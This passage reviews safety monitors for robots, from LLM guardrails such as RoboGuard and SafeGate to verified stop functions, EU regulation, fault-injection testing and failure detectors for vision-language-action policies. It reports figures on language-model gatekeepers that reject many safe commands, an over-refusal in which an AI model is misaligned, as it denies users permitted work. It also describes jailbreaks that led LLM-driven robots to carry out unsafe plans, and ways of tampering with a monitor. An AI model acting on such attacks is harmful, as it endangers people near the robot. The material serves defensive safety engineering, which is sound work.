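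A rule such as "do not harm humans" is too vague to check. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which makes such rules specific to the robot's surroundings. The designer writes the general rules and describes what the robot can do. While the robot runs, a language model reads these together with the robot's current map and writes constraints in temporal logic. For example, a rule against blocking emergency exits could become a ban on driving to the mapped area in front of an exit.

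This language model is separate from the one that plans the robot's actions. It never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot use them to make it abandon the rules. An ordinary program then checks the plan against the constraints and, if the plan violates any, replaces it with one that satisfies them all.

The team tested RoboGuard on a wheeled robot and in simulation against jailbreaks, instructions designed to get around a language model's safety training. RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to under 2.5%. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the constraints, but they note that this makes the robot safe only if the language model has inferred the right constraints.

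RoboGuard did much worse in a test by the developers of a competing system, SafeGate (*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*). SafeGate analyses a command before the robot makes a plan. A language model looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for dangers that the finished task would leave behind. It first considers the command alone, then adds the surroundings, and finally the person the robot is serving.

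In a second step, SafeGate matches each hazard to a template from a hand-written library, which contains the conditions that prevent the hazard. It then applies fixed rules to accept the command, reject it or ask a person. It rejects a command that involves a severe hazard nothing can prevent, and asks if a hazard has no template or important information is missing. If it accepts the command, it turns the templates into conditions for the monitor to check during the task.

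The team compared five systems on 230 commands. SELP is another system that checks plans against logical constraints, and the two general-purpose language models had only a written prompt:

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% |

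The two results for RoboGuard are compatible because the tests contained different hazards. RoboGuard's developers tested whether a user could make the robot break rules the developers had written in advance. Many of the dangerous commands in the SafeGate tests broke no such rule. For example, "bring the bottle to the person" is dangerous only if the bottle contains something harmful, and the command doesn't specify the contents. In 30 simulated scenarios built around such gaps and combinations, RoboGuard accepted 28 dangerous commands and SafeGate accepted none.

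SafeGate's perfect score probably overstates how well it works, since the same team developed the system, the first template library and the test commands. SafeGate also asked for clarification on only 28% of the ambiguous commands, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are old models, so newer ones may reject fewer safe commands.

Language models can also help with hazard analysis. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with household robots, whose tasks nobody can list in advance because they may receive any instruction. ARGOS splits an instruction into elements such as "child" and "delivery" and looks up their physical properties in a collection prepared by experts. A language model then works out how these properties could combine to cause harm.

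In one example, a robot is carrying hot soup when a child runs in front of it. An emergency stop prevents a collision but can spill the soup and scald the child. ARGOS therefore produced a requirement to limit braking while the robot carries something hot. It did not calculate the limit, so an engineer would still have to choose a number and check that the robot can stop in time.

ARGOS expanded 48 starting situations into 365 hazard scenarios. Three reviewers scored a sample of 108 scenarios without knowing which method had produced them. ARGOS scored 7.3 out of 10 for uncovering rare risks, compared with 6.4 for a plain language model and 5.3 for one that reasoned step by step, whose scenarios the reviewers found repetitive. These scores measure the quality of the hazards ARGOS found, not how many it missed. Chen and colleagues intend ARGOS to assist experts, and somebody still has to turn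 the list of requirements it produces into a monitor.

### Why few monitors use generated rules

Researchers at LAAS-CNRS write that designers typically specify safety rules ad hoc. Gleirscher and colleagues likewise find that engineers have little support for turning a hazard analysis into a working safety controller. Both groups develop tools for this work, so they may overstate the problem, and neither has counted how many monitors use generated rules. But the in-service monitors described above fit their account; the F-16's threshold, for example, came from a study of pilots.

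The simplest explanation is that a shutdown rule is easy to write. The British factory needed only two sensors and an emergency stop to protect its operator. With only one possible intervention, there are almost no alternatives to search through. A shutdown mostly wastes working time, and a factory has people who can restart the machine. Gleirscher and colleagues note that frequent shutdowns still limit how closely people and robots can work together, but a company can accept that more easily than an injury. The explanation works less well for the airport robot, which has nobody beside it.

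Better rules often need extra hardware too. The airport robot needed a third laser, and the KUKA robot a way to lock its gripper. A company that has not paid for such additions has little use for a program that chooses between interventions. This obstacle is smaller for robot arms designed to work with people. ISO/TS 15066 describes four safety modes for them:

- a stop with the power on
- guidance by hand
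- speed that depends on the person's distance
- limited force

An arm that supports all four gives the monitor a real choice without new equipment.

Formal models also require scarce skills. The workflow in *YAP* (Gleirscher, 2020) has twelve steps. The engineer models the whole process, lists the hazards of each activity, scores the risk of individual actions, adds probabilities for human error and sensor failure, and designs the responses. The engineer needs two specialised languages and, as Gleirscher notes, substantial knowledge of the process model. Masson found it similarly arduous to model the zones around the airport robot. An engineer writing a shutdown rule by hand needs only a hazard, a sensor and a threshold.

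Some tools make it easier to write rules by hand. Gleirscher (2019), in *Risk Structures*, mentions one by Sorin and colleagues that generates a monitor from if-then rules, which they tried on a farm vehicle. Engineers can learn such rules quickly, but Gleirscher suggests that the tool would benefit from treating conflicting interventions more formally.

Language models reduce the need for formal notation, but experts still wrote LabGuard's checks, SafeGate's templates and ARGOS's list of physical properties. That work could be worthwhile if many robots shared the same library.

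Companies cannot simply copy each other's rules because hazards depend on the site. Few places other than an airport need a robot that passes just above lamps but keeps away from people. Site differences are a weaker explanation for the lack of generated rules, since a method for generating rules can be reused at other sites, although somebody has to build a new model for each one. LabGuard had a similar problem with text. When the rules came from unfamiliar sources, its score for recognising when a rule applies fell from 93.8 to 76.5, and its score for partly matching conditions fell from 87.5 to 20.4.

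Computing time only partly explains why most rules are still written by hand. PRISM handled the work cell in under a minute, although the researchers had first reduced every position to one of a few locations. SMOF's search failed on the airport robot's collision rule, but the model checker was still useful for verifying a handwritten strategy. A search is most useful for medium-sized problems, such as the KUKA robot's arm, because simpler rules don't need one and the largest problems may be too big for it to solve.

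A newer obstacle is that open-ended instructions limit what a fixed list of hazards can cover, as RoboGuard's 28 failures in 30 scenarios illustrate. Physical limits are less affected, because a maximum speed applies whatever the user asks for. Open-ended instructions cannot explain why designers wrote rules by hand for robots with fixed tasks.

Generated rules still have to be tested. Gleirscher and Peleska point out that safety standards generally require testing before a system enters service. The benefit of generating rules is also hard to estimate in advance. Gleirscher and Calinescu compared their policies with one another, but not with the emergency stops the factory already had, so a manager can't tell from their results how much production a generated monitor would save.

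### Whether few methods still exist

Masson and colleagues' 2018 statement that few systematic methods exist is out of date for research. Shields and learned invariants already existed then, and methods that use risk models and language models have appeared since. The statement still holds for methods that start from a hazard analysis, choose the interventions and check that the robot can go on working. Of the methods described here, only SMOF and synthesis from a risk model do all three.

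Evidence of industrial use is much thinner:

| Source of rules | Closest documented step towards industrial use |
|---|---|
| Model checking with SMOF | Studies on industrial partners' robots, including one from Kuhn that feeds livestock |
| Risk model | A digital twin of a factory's work cell, and a mobile robot in a prototype cell |
| Recorded runs | A drone in a motion-capture room, and a small commercial program for a humanoid robot |
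| Language models | Simulations and experiments with research robots |

*Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, by Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues, uses probabilistic model checking to generate a mobile robot's safety controller. The University of York has also published the risk-model method as guidance for engineers, in Gleirscher and Calinescu's *Verification of deciding requirements*. The guidance makes the method easier to adopt but is not evidence that anyone has adopted it.

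None of these accounts describes a generated monitor in routine use. Such monitors may exist, since companies seldom publish how they wrote their safety rules. But the available evidence suggests that methods for generating monitors are no longer scarce and that they now lack users.

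## Building the monitor as a separate and dependable channel

SMOF's proofs assume that the monitor has no faults and its sensors are perfect. Engineers have to make these assumptions nearly true on the real robot, mainly by keeping the monitor independent of anything that could fail along with the main controller.

### What independence requires

Running the monitor as a separate program is not enough. If it shares any of the following with the main controller, a single failure can disable both:

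| What the monitor needs | What can happen if it shares |
|---|---|
| Its own computer | An overload or crash freezes the controller and the monitor together |
| Its own power supply | A blown fuse leaves nothing to order a stop |
| Its own sensors | A dirty laser hides a person from both |
| A direct path to the brakes | A crashed motor program ignores the monitor's command |

Brakes can also be built to engage without power. Springs press them on, and an electric current holds them open, so the robot stops if the current fails.

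A common-cause failure is a single failure that defeats several protections, and even a small share of these can cause most of the dangerous errors that get past a monitor. Suppose the main controller makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of these errors. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error gets through once in a million hours. But if 5% of the controller's errors come from a faulty laser sensor that the monitor also uses, the monitor misses all of those, and one gets through about every 20,000 hours, even with better monitor software.

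A second laser of the same model still works if the first one breaks, but fog or a dark coat can make both fail at once. A sensor that works on a different principle, such as radar, is less likely to fail in the same conditions.

When a sensor degrades without failing completely, a safety kernel can widen the safety margins, as Casimiro and colleagues proposed. The airport robot's threshold for pedestrians was 3.8 metres before allowing for measurement errors. Suppose dirt on the laser adds an error of 0.5 metres and makes the monitor wait 0.2 seconds longer for a usable reading. The threshold then grows to 4.8 metres. If the dirty laser can detect pedestrians only within 4 metres, the robot can no longer drive safely at full speed. At half speed the threshold is 2.8 metres, so the kernel can let the robot continue at that speed.

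This works only if the kernel detects that the sensor has deteriorated. A laser that keeps repeating its last scan still produces plausible distances. Numbering the scans reveals the repetition, and comparing the readings with a second sensor's can reveal ones that are new but wrong.

### Safe-ROS: a verified function over an unverified controller

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a prototype of such a channel for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. Standard, unverified ROS navigation software drives the robot. A separate safety system supervises that software using "safety instrumented functions", a process-industry term for functions that take a specific action when a dangerous condition arises.

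The prototype has one such function, for one requirement: if the robot detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres, it must stop immediately. This takes three steps:

1. A program reads each laser scan and finds the shortest distance. If it is below 5 centimetres, the program gives the safety agent the belief "too close".
2. The agent, a small program that acts on explicit beliefs, has a single plan. It orders a stop and adds the belief "stopped".
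3. An orchestrator sits between the navigation software and the motors. It normally forwards speed commands, but after a stop order it replaces them with zero.

The team checked the agent with a model checker and the orchestrator's logic with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool. The property for the agent was

G(too_close → F stopped)

which means that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. The requirement said "immediately", but the model checker cannot handle explicit times. The agent also adds the belief "stopped" itself, straight after sending the order, so the property would hold even if the wheels kept turning. Finally, the environment printed in the paper supplies "stopped" at random but never "too close". If the full code does the same, the property holds trivially, because its condition never arises.

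The Dafny proof is more informative because it shows that the orchestrator outputs zero speed whenever a stop is in force and otherwise forwards the command unchanged.

In simulation, the robot visited three inspection points, and the safety function stopped it repeatedly, even after the team adjusted the route planner. In the laboratory, the team moved obstacles while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped every time. These tests show that the parts work together, but they did not measure reaction time against the margin. If a robot brakes at 1 m/s² and reacts in 0.1 seconds (assumed figures), it can stop within 5 centimetres only at speeds below about 0.23 m/s.

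Benjumea and colleagues write that the control and safety systems should be independent, diverse and segregated. In their prototype, the two systems use different programming languages but share the same laser and computer. The proofs do not cover perception errors, message delays or faulty motors, and the team left fault injection to future work. The team also acknowledges that stopping near a hazard may be unsafe, and that a simple hardware cut-off could do what the monitoring agent does now. The agent would be more useful for responses such as guiding the robot back to a door.

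Another weakness of the design is that the orchestrator forwards commands unless the safety agent sends a stop order, so it would keep forwarding them if the agent crashed before detecting an obstacle. A safer orchestrator would require a regular "all clear" and stop the robot when one is overdue. The proof also does not cover the release of a stop as the paper describes it. According to the paper, normal driving resumes when stop orders cease, but in the Dafny model only an explicit message can clear a stop.

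### ROSMonitoring: coordinating programs that ignore each other

Some hazards come from the interaction of two programs that each work correctly. In Paltrinieri and Ferrando's simulated robot, one program controls driving and another controls the arm, and each runs without regard to what the other is doing. Under the rules in their ROSMonitoring setup, the robot may start driving only with its arm in a safe position, and while driving it must not begin a new arm movement or open its gripper.

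In one trial, the robot picked up a box and started a five-metre drive. After two metres, a test program sent a request to open the gripper. The robot dropped the box when it ran without the monitor, but when the monitor was running, it blocked the request and the gripper stayed shut. The robot kept driving because blocking one request does not interrupt another that is already running.

ROS 2 calls a long-running job of this kind an action. To measure how much the monitor slows actions down, the team used very short computing jobs instead of robot movements. The median run took 6.5 times as long with the monitor. For the jobs that returned the most data, the median delay was 17 milliseconds per action, which hardly matters for a drive lasting a minute. The airport robot would travel 2.4 centimetres in 17 milliseconds.

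A safety margin depends on the longest delay, however, and the tests do not establish what that is. Every message waits for a verdict over one shared connection, but the tests ran jobs one at a time and so did not measure the wait when several are active. Requests to cancel an action go through the same checks and could be delayed too. ROSMonitoring is therefore better suited to coordinating a robot's programs than to serving as its last safety barrier, which needs its own path to the brakes.

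### LeanSafeHRC: proving the code that runs

Translating a verified strategy into a program can introduce errors. Rashid (2026), in *LEANSAFEHRC*, avoids this step by writing the monitor in Lean, a language for both programs and machine-checked proofs, so the proofs apply directly to the functions that make the monitor's decisions.

The monitor is for a robot that works beside a person. It reads their distance, the robot's speed, the contact force and an emergency signal, and assigns one of four levels of risk:

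| Risk | Example | Permitted actions | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | The person is absent or far away | Any | Continue |
| Warning | The person is fairly close, or the robot is too fast | Slow down or stop | Slow down |
| Danger | The person is very close, or the force is too high | Protective or emergency stop | Protective stop |
| Emergency | The emergency signal is on | Emergency stop | Emergency stop |

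Lean has checked that the monitor always chooses the mildest permitted action. The robot continues unrestricted only if the risk level is "safe". An additional violation can raise the risk level but never lower it. Rashid ran seven scenarios as examples, but the theorems cover every possible input.

The proofs also hold for every possible threshold, including bad ones such as a stopping distance of zero. They establish that the program follows its table, which is a modest result for a table this small, and they do not model how the robot or the person moves. SMOF, by contrast, models the robot but does not verify the final code. A designer could use both, and take the thresholds from a margin calculation.

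The proof does not cover reading the sensors or exchanging messages with the robot, and the monitor has not yet run on a physical robot. If a faulty sensor reports that nobody is there, the monitor can behave exactly as proved and still let the robot continue.

### Integrity levels and stop categories

No monitor is perfectly reliable, so functional-safety standards specify how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously. IEC 61508, the general standard, defines four safety integrity levels (SIL). ISO 13849-1, which is specific to machinery, uses performance levels from a to e. For functions in continuous or frequent use, they compare as follows:

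| SIL | Performance level | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b or c | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | d | 1 to 10 million hours |
| 3 | e | 10 to 100 million hours |
| 4 | none | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

Under ISO 13849-1, the required level depends on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the danger. The airport robot requires level d because it could seriously injure somebody and, although people are rarely on the runway, at night they might not see the robot in time. If 100 such robots each worked three hours a night, monitors that only just met level d would fail dangerously about once in nine years across the fleet. Monitors at the bottom of SIL 1 would fail dangerously about once a year.

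Operating experience alone can rarely demonstrate such figures. Claims Journal reported in September 2026 that Agility's humanoids had logged more than 65,000 hours. Even if no safety function had failed in that time, engineers could claim with 95% confidence only that dangerous failures occur less than once per 22,000 hours. Demonstrating SIL 2 this way would take three million hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of components, the redundancy between them and the share of faults that self-tests detect. For software, they follow a prescribed development process.

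An integrity level also does not make a rule correct. A SIL 3 monitor can still brake too late every time on a wet floor if its designer assumed a dry one.

The choice of stop affects what the safety function has to keep working. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories:

| Category | What happens | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors is cut at once | A balancing robot falls, and a moving one may coast |
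| 1 | The robot stops under control, then loses power | Control must work until the robot has stopped |
| 2 | The robot stops under control and keeps its power | A fault could set it moving again |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 2 suits a monitor that interrupts the robot often and lets it resume, but something then has to keep checking that the robot stays still.

### Which standard applies to which robot

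Standards for particular kinds of robot are at very different stages. The table gives the latest stages listed in mid-2026:

| Standard | Robots covered | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and the work cells around them | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots for personal and professional use | Final draft |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must balance actively | Committee draft, open for comment |
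| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft |

Part 2 of ISO 10218, published in February 2025, covers the whole application, from integration to decommissioning (ISO, 2025). A company that buys a compliant arm therefore still has to assess the cell it builds around the arm. The KUKA robot's arm and factory cell fall within the standard's scope, while the airport robot is closer to a professional service robot.

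The revision of ISO 13482 has been slow. According to DPS, the Albanian standards body, the final draft was registered on 24 July 2025, and ISO still listed it at that stage almost a year later. The 2014 edition remains current until the new one appears.

ISO's draft for balancing robots covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to a humanoid in a home. A second part, on integrating these robots into applications, is still to come. The planned common standard, which ISO lists as a working draft, is further from completion.

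### What EU law requires from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Under it, software can be a safety component. If a safety function uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", a third party must assess it. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* confirms that this applies whether the function is a separate component or built into the machine.

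The obligation depends on the safety function, not on how the rest of the robot works. A learned planner does not trigger it if the monitor is a fixed speed limit, but a learned person detector that the monitor relies on may. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep machine learning out of the monitor. The regulation's definitions do not explain "self-evolving", so manufacturers and regulators could disagree about whether the term covers a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

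Several of the regulation's other requirements also affect monitors, including those without machine learning:

| Requirement | Consequence for the monitor |
|---|---|
| The risk assessment fixes the limits of safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings if that could create a hazard | The monitor may not learn its way to a dangerously loose threshold |
| If power or communication fails, protective devices must remain effective or command a stop | Silence must not mean "go" |
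| After a normal stop, the motors must lose their power | A balancing robot first has to reach a stable position |
| Resetting an emergency stop may permit a restart but not cause one | The release needs a separate command to start |
| Autonomous machines must record the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep the data for a year | Investigators can find out why the monitor did or did not act |

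The Digital Omnibus amendment removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. The Council gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Commission has until August 2028 to add corresponding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves a gap. They describe a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a colleague, with no record that would let the driver find out why. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this by requiring autonomous machines to record such decisions. But the data are only for demonstrating compliance when a national authority asks, so the driver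 may never see them. Ståhl and Romani are also right to raise the issue of training data, which none of the requirements in the table covers.

### Testing the monitor with deliberate faults

A monitor may go months without having to act, so normal operation reveals little about whether it would work. Engineers can find out by causing faults on purpose:

| Injected fault | Response to look for |
|---|---|
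| The laser stops sending | The robot stops when a reading is overdue |
| The laser repeats its last scan | The monitor notices the repetition and stops the robot |
| Distances read 0.5 metres too long | The margin covers the error, or a second sensor exposes it |
| Messages arrive 0.2 seconds late | The monitor widens the threshold or stops the robot |
| The main controller accelerates towards an obstacle | The robot brakes before reaching the limit |
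| The main controller crashes with the motors running | The robot brakes without the controller's help |
| The monitor itself crashes or loses power | The brakes come on |

A test could proceed as follows:

1. List everything the monitor shares with the main controller, and every number behind the safety margin. Each entry needs at least one fault.
2. Use the final hardware, with a dummy in place of a person. A simulation can miss violations, as it did for Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot.
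3. Inject one fault at a time, at top speed and on the worst permitted floor. Vary the moment, since a fault just after a sensor reading takes longest to notice. Then combine faults that could plausibly occur together.
4. Measure with an external camera or sensor, because the fault may also corrupt the robot's own clock and logs.
5. Compare the longest reaction time and stopping distance with the values assumed in the margin.
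6. Remove the fault and observe how the robot recovers.
7. Repeat the tests after any change to the sensors, brakes or software.

Suppose the airport robot reacts in 0.22 seconds on average over 50 runs, but once takes 0.38. The average is within the assumed 0.3 seconds, but the slowest run would need a threshold of 4.0 metres instead of 3.8. The designer has to remove the cause of the delay or widen the margin. Fifty runs are also too few to detect rare delays reliably. A delay that occurs in one run out of 500 would go undetected in nine out of ten such tests, so the designer also needs to analyse the software's worst-case timing.

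Recovery needs as much care as the stop. While the monitor holds the brakes, the main controller may keep requesting more speed or let old commands queue up, and the robot could lurch forward when the brakes release. The test should confirm that the robot discards those commands, that a missing sensor reading never counts as "all clear", and that restarting the monitor does not cancel a stop.

Some checks should be part of everyday use. The European Union's regulation requires manufacturers to let users test safety functions where applicable. Before each mission, the airport robot could drive at 0.5 metres per second and brake. With its assumed reaction time, it should stop within about 0.28 metres on a dry surface. A stopping distance of 0.40 metres would mean that the brakes are delivering only half their assumed force, perhaps because the runway is wet. The robot would then need wider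 margins that night.

### Protecting the monitor from tampering

Fault tests cover accidents, but an attacker can look for a combination of faults that nobody tested. The monitor is the last barrier, and an attacker can disable it without switching anything off. False sensor data can make a blocked path look clear. If an attacker changes the braking threshold from 3.8 metres to 0.38, the monitor keeps running and may pass its self-tests, but it brakes far too late. A malicious update could replace the rules altogether.

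The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must also be able to identify its installed safety software and collect evidence of any modification, legitimate or not. This evidence helps investigators after an injury but does not prevent one, so the monitor should check its rules and software when it starts and keep the robot at a standstill if they differ from the approved version.

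Separation also improves security. If the main controller cannot write to the monitor's memory or install its updates, the monitor keeps working even if an intruder takes over the controller. Updates need a digital signature, and a change to a threshold should need a second person's approval and a new round of fault tests. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most focus on physical safety and fewer on cybersecurity.

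A robot that stops at any sign of tampering is easy for an attacker to strand. A stranded robot could be dangerous on a runway, so the operator still needs a way to fetch it quickly.

Legitimate users may also disable a monitor, for example an F-16 pilot annoyed by its needless pull-ups. Passwords and signatures offer little protection against people who are authorised to change the settings and have stopped trusting the alarms.

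## Testing whether alarms are worth acting on when a learned policy drives the robot

Alarms are especially hard to get right when a learned policy drives the robot. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The same model may fold cloth, stack plates and put a knife in a bowl without being programmed for any of these tasks. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for such models, reports that VLAs have success rates of up to 80 or 90% on familiar tasks but only 30 to 60% on new ones.

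### Failures that cross no threshold

A speed limit works as well for a VLA as for any other controller, but many of a VLA's failures violate no limit. In one of *SAFE*'s examples, the gripper misses an object and the arm still makes the placing movement, at a normal speed and in a permitted position. A rule could forbid the placing movement while the gripper is empty, but a person or a language model would have to write such a rule for every new task.

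Even the wording of an instruction can cause a failure. In *OGAM* (2026), four VLAs carried out all ten standard instructions. When the researchers paraphrased the instructions but kept the task, scene and starting position the same, the success rate fell to 48% for the weakest model, OpenVLA, and 92% for the strongest, π0.5. Because the physical conditions were unchanged, no sensor threshold could have predicted at the start which runs would fail.

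### What learned monitors measure

**Internal representations.** A VLA computes long lists of numbers as it turns an image into movement. *SAFE* found that these numbers look similar when the model is failing, even on different tasks. It uses a small trained network to turn them into a failure score in less than a millisecond per step.

The training data only recorded whether each run succeeded, so the network learned to treat every step of a failed run as a failure, including the normal steps before the mistake. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) instead required the most suspicious step of a failed run to score higher than the most suspicious step of a successful one. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failed runs the monitor flagged and the share of successful runs it did not flag. On a real robot arm doing unfamiliar tasks with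 cubes, their monitor reached 91%, compared with 80% for *SAFE*. On familiar cube tasks, *SAFE* was slightly better, at 99% compared with 97%.

**Disagreement between sampled actions.** Many policies plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a monitor called STAC that compares the overlapping parts. A policy whose plans keep changing is probably failing, but two plans may also differ because there are two good ways around an obstacle. STAC therefore samples a batch of plans each time, compares the batches statistically and adds up the differences over the run. According to *SAFE*, drawing ten samples instead of one makes one common VLA 2.2 times slower.

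A policy can also be consistently wrong, for example by confidently putting an object in the wrong place. Agia's full system, Sentinel, adds to STAC a vision-language model that watches the video and judges whether the robot is making progress. In simulated tests with mostly consistent failures, STAC alone caught 44% of failures and Sentinel caught 93%. When a real robot pushed a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised a false alarm in one of ten successful runs. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable when a robot is stuck but too slow to prevent an imminent collision.

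Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, found a faster way to measure progress. A linear formula estimates from the VLA's internal numbers how much of the task remains, and the monitor raises an alarm when

estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ) > δ

where t is the current step, μ the average length of a successful run and δ the threshold. If successful runs take 100 steps on average, half the task should remain at step 50. An estimate of 0.8 would then give a score of 0.3.

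At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of successful simulated runs, this monitor caught 19% of failures by the halfway point and 64% by the end. When a real robot poured coffee beans, it did worse than guessing, scoring 0.26 where guessing would score 0.5. This may be because spilled beans take up little of the image and normal movements can cause spills. Yet versions that had not trained on pouring scored 0.84 on the same task. These scores are unstable because each task had only 20 runs.

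**Predicted outcomes.** *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses one network to score the current image and another to predict the outcome of the proposed movements. The monitor raises an alarm if the score for either the current image or the predicted outcome is too high, so it can warn before the robot moves. The prediction adds 14 milliseconds to the 67 the policy already needs. On a real robot, balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates. The robot did not react to the alarms during these tests, so the results measure only how well the monitor predicts failure.

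### Calibrating the alarm on successful runs

All these monitors produce a score, and the designer has to decide how high it must be to trigger an alarm. The usual method is to record the scores in successful runs and choose a threshold that few of them exceed. A statistical technique called conformal prediction can set the threshold to guarantee that the chance of a false alarm in a new successful run is at most α, a figure the designer chooses. Scores often change during a normal run, so *SAFE* and several later monitors use a threshold that varies with time.

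The guarantee depends on how many successful runs the designer uses to set the threshold. Agia used ten for the chair. With ten runs, even a threshold set at the highest score can give a false alarm in up to one new run in eleven, or 9%, because the new run is as likely as each of the other ten to have the highest score. A guarantee of 5% takes at least 19 runs.

The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. Agia acknowledges that the method gives no formal guarantee of detecting failures.

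The new runs must also resemble the recorded ones. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) points out that clutter, different lighting or new wording can make a threshold unreliable. It adds runs with extra objects and paraphrased instructions to the training and calibration data. This raised *SAFE*'s F1 score on a real arm from 0.41 to 0.54 with one VLA and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another. For the first VLA, however, an alarm that went off in every run would have scored 0.73.

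### ActFovea: a monitor that also intervenes

*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that tries to repair a problem before giving up. It checks whether the camera images, joint positions and recent commands are all consistent with the same motion. For instance, if the joints have moved but the image hasn't changed, the image is probably out of date.

The monitor's response depends on the type of mismatch. If a pattern covers part of the image, the monitor reconstructs the hidden area using an earlier clean image. If the image is slightly late, the monitor shifts it to match the arm's current position. It then checks the movements the policy proposes and can slow them down or carry out only the first few. If the image has frozen, the monitor can't repair it, so it stops the arm and ends the run.

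Yu and colleagues tested this in simulation, with 2,000 runs for each condition:

| Disturbance | Tasks completed without ActFovea | Tasks completed with ActFovea |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern over part of the image | 49.3% | 90.3% |
| Images three frames late | 76.2% | 86.0% |
| Movements that drift off course | 83.1% | 90.1% |
| Frozen image | 3.1% | 0%, but all runs stopped in time |

Without disturbances, ActFovea left the success rate at about 93%. When the image froze, the arm made two more small movements after detection, compared with 259 when the researchers disabled the stop. For drifting movements, replanning more often worked almost as well (89.9%), but it worsened results when images were late or partly covered.

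The 90.3% is probably optimistic for real obstructions, because the test used exactly what the repair assumes, a semi-transparent pattern that appears after a clean start. A splash on the lens may behave differently. Yu and colleagues also state that their "safe failure" means only that the arm stops moving, with no formal guarantee that it avoids collisions.

### Replaying failures from saved states

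To find out whether an alarm is worth acting on, researchers must compare what happens with and without an intervention from the same moment. They can do this in simulation, where they can return the robot to an exact earlier state. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for two vision-language-action models (VLAs), OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on tabletop tasks. The researchers recorded 1,562 runs, of which 262 failed, and saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every eight or ten steps. They then restarted the simulation from these saved states to produce 128,340 alternative continuations, or branches.

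In some branches the policy continued without interruption. In others the arm first followed a fixed recovery routine. It paused, in some cases lowered and opened its gripper, then backed away and returned control to the policy. Small random changes to the arm's movements made the branches differ. The researchers called a state recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of finishing the task within the original limit of 220 steps was at least 50%.

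| Policy and conditions | Failed runs | Recoverable at some point if the policy continued | Recoverable at some point with the recovery routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered scenes | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered scenes | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened by moderate noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened by stronger noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, at least one of the two methods could recover 34 of the 66 failures. Whether a robot can still be saved depends on what the monitor can do as well as on the situation. The same recovery routine helped in the first row but did harm in the last two, so a designer has to test a routine with the policy it is meant to rescue.

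Opportunities to recover also end early. In the first row, with both options available, the median run was last recoverable at step 64. One tested monitor raises an alarm when the gripper has barely moved for some time, and its alarms in failed runs came at step 133 on average. Late alarms are not entirely due to the monitor, because in the OpenVLA-OFT runs an alarm at a random moment would also have come too late in about 73% of recoverable failures.

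### The break-even false-alarm rate

Even when a run can't be rescued, an alarm can save time by ending it early so that the robot can reset the scene and start again. But a false alarm ends a run that would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked out how many false alarms a monitor can raise before it wastes more time than it saves.

They set the cost of one reset at 1 and priced time so that a typical successful run costs 0.1. The other quantities come from ordinary records of the robot's runs:

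| Symbol | Meaning | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Share of runs that fail | 0.1372 | 0.1143 |
| d | Share of failures the monitor detects | 0.879 | 0.519 |
| c | Cost of one step | 0.1 ÷ 97 | 0.1 ÷ 112 |
| T_f | Length of a failed run | 220 | 220 |
| t_d | Average step of a correct alarm | 133.0 | 129.3 |
| t_fa | Average step of a false alarm | 61.9 | 62.7 |
| T_s | Average length the falsely stopped runs would have had | 116.0 | 128.87 |
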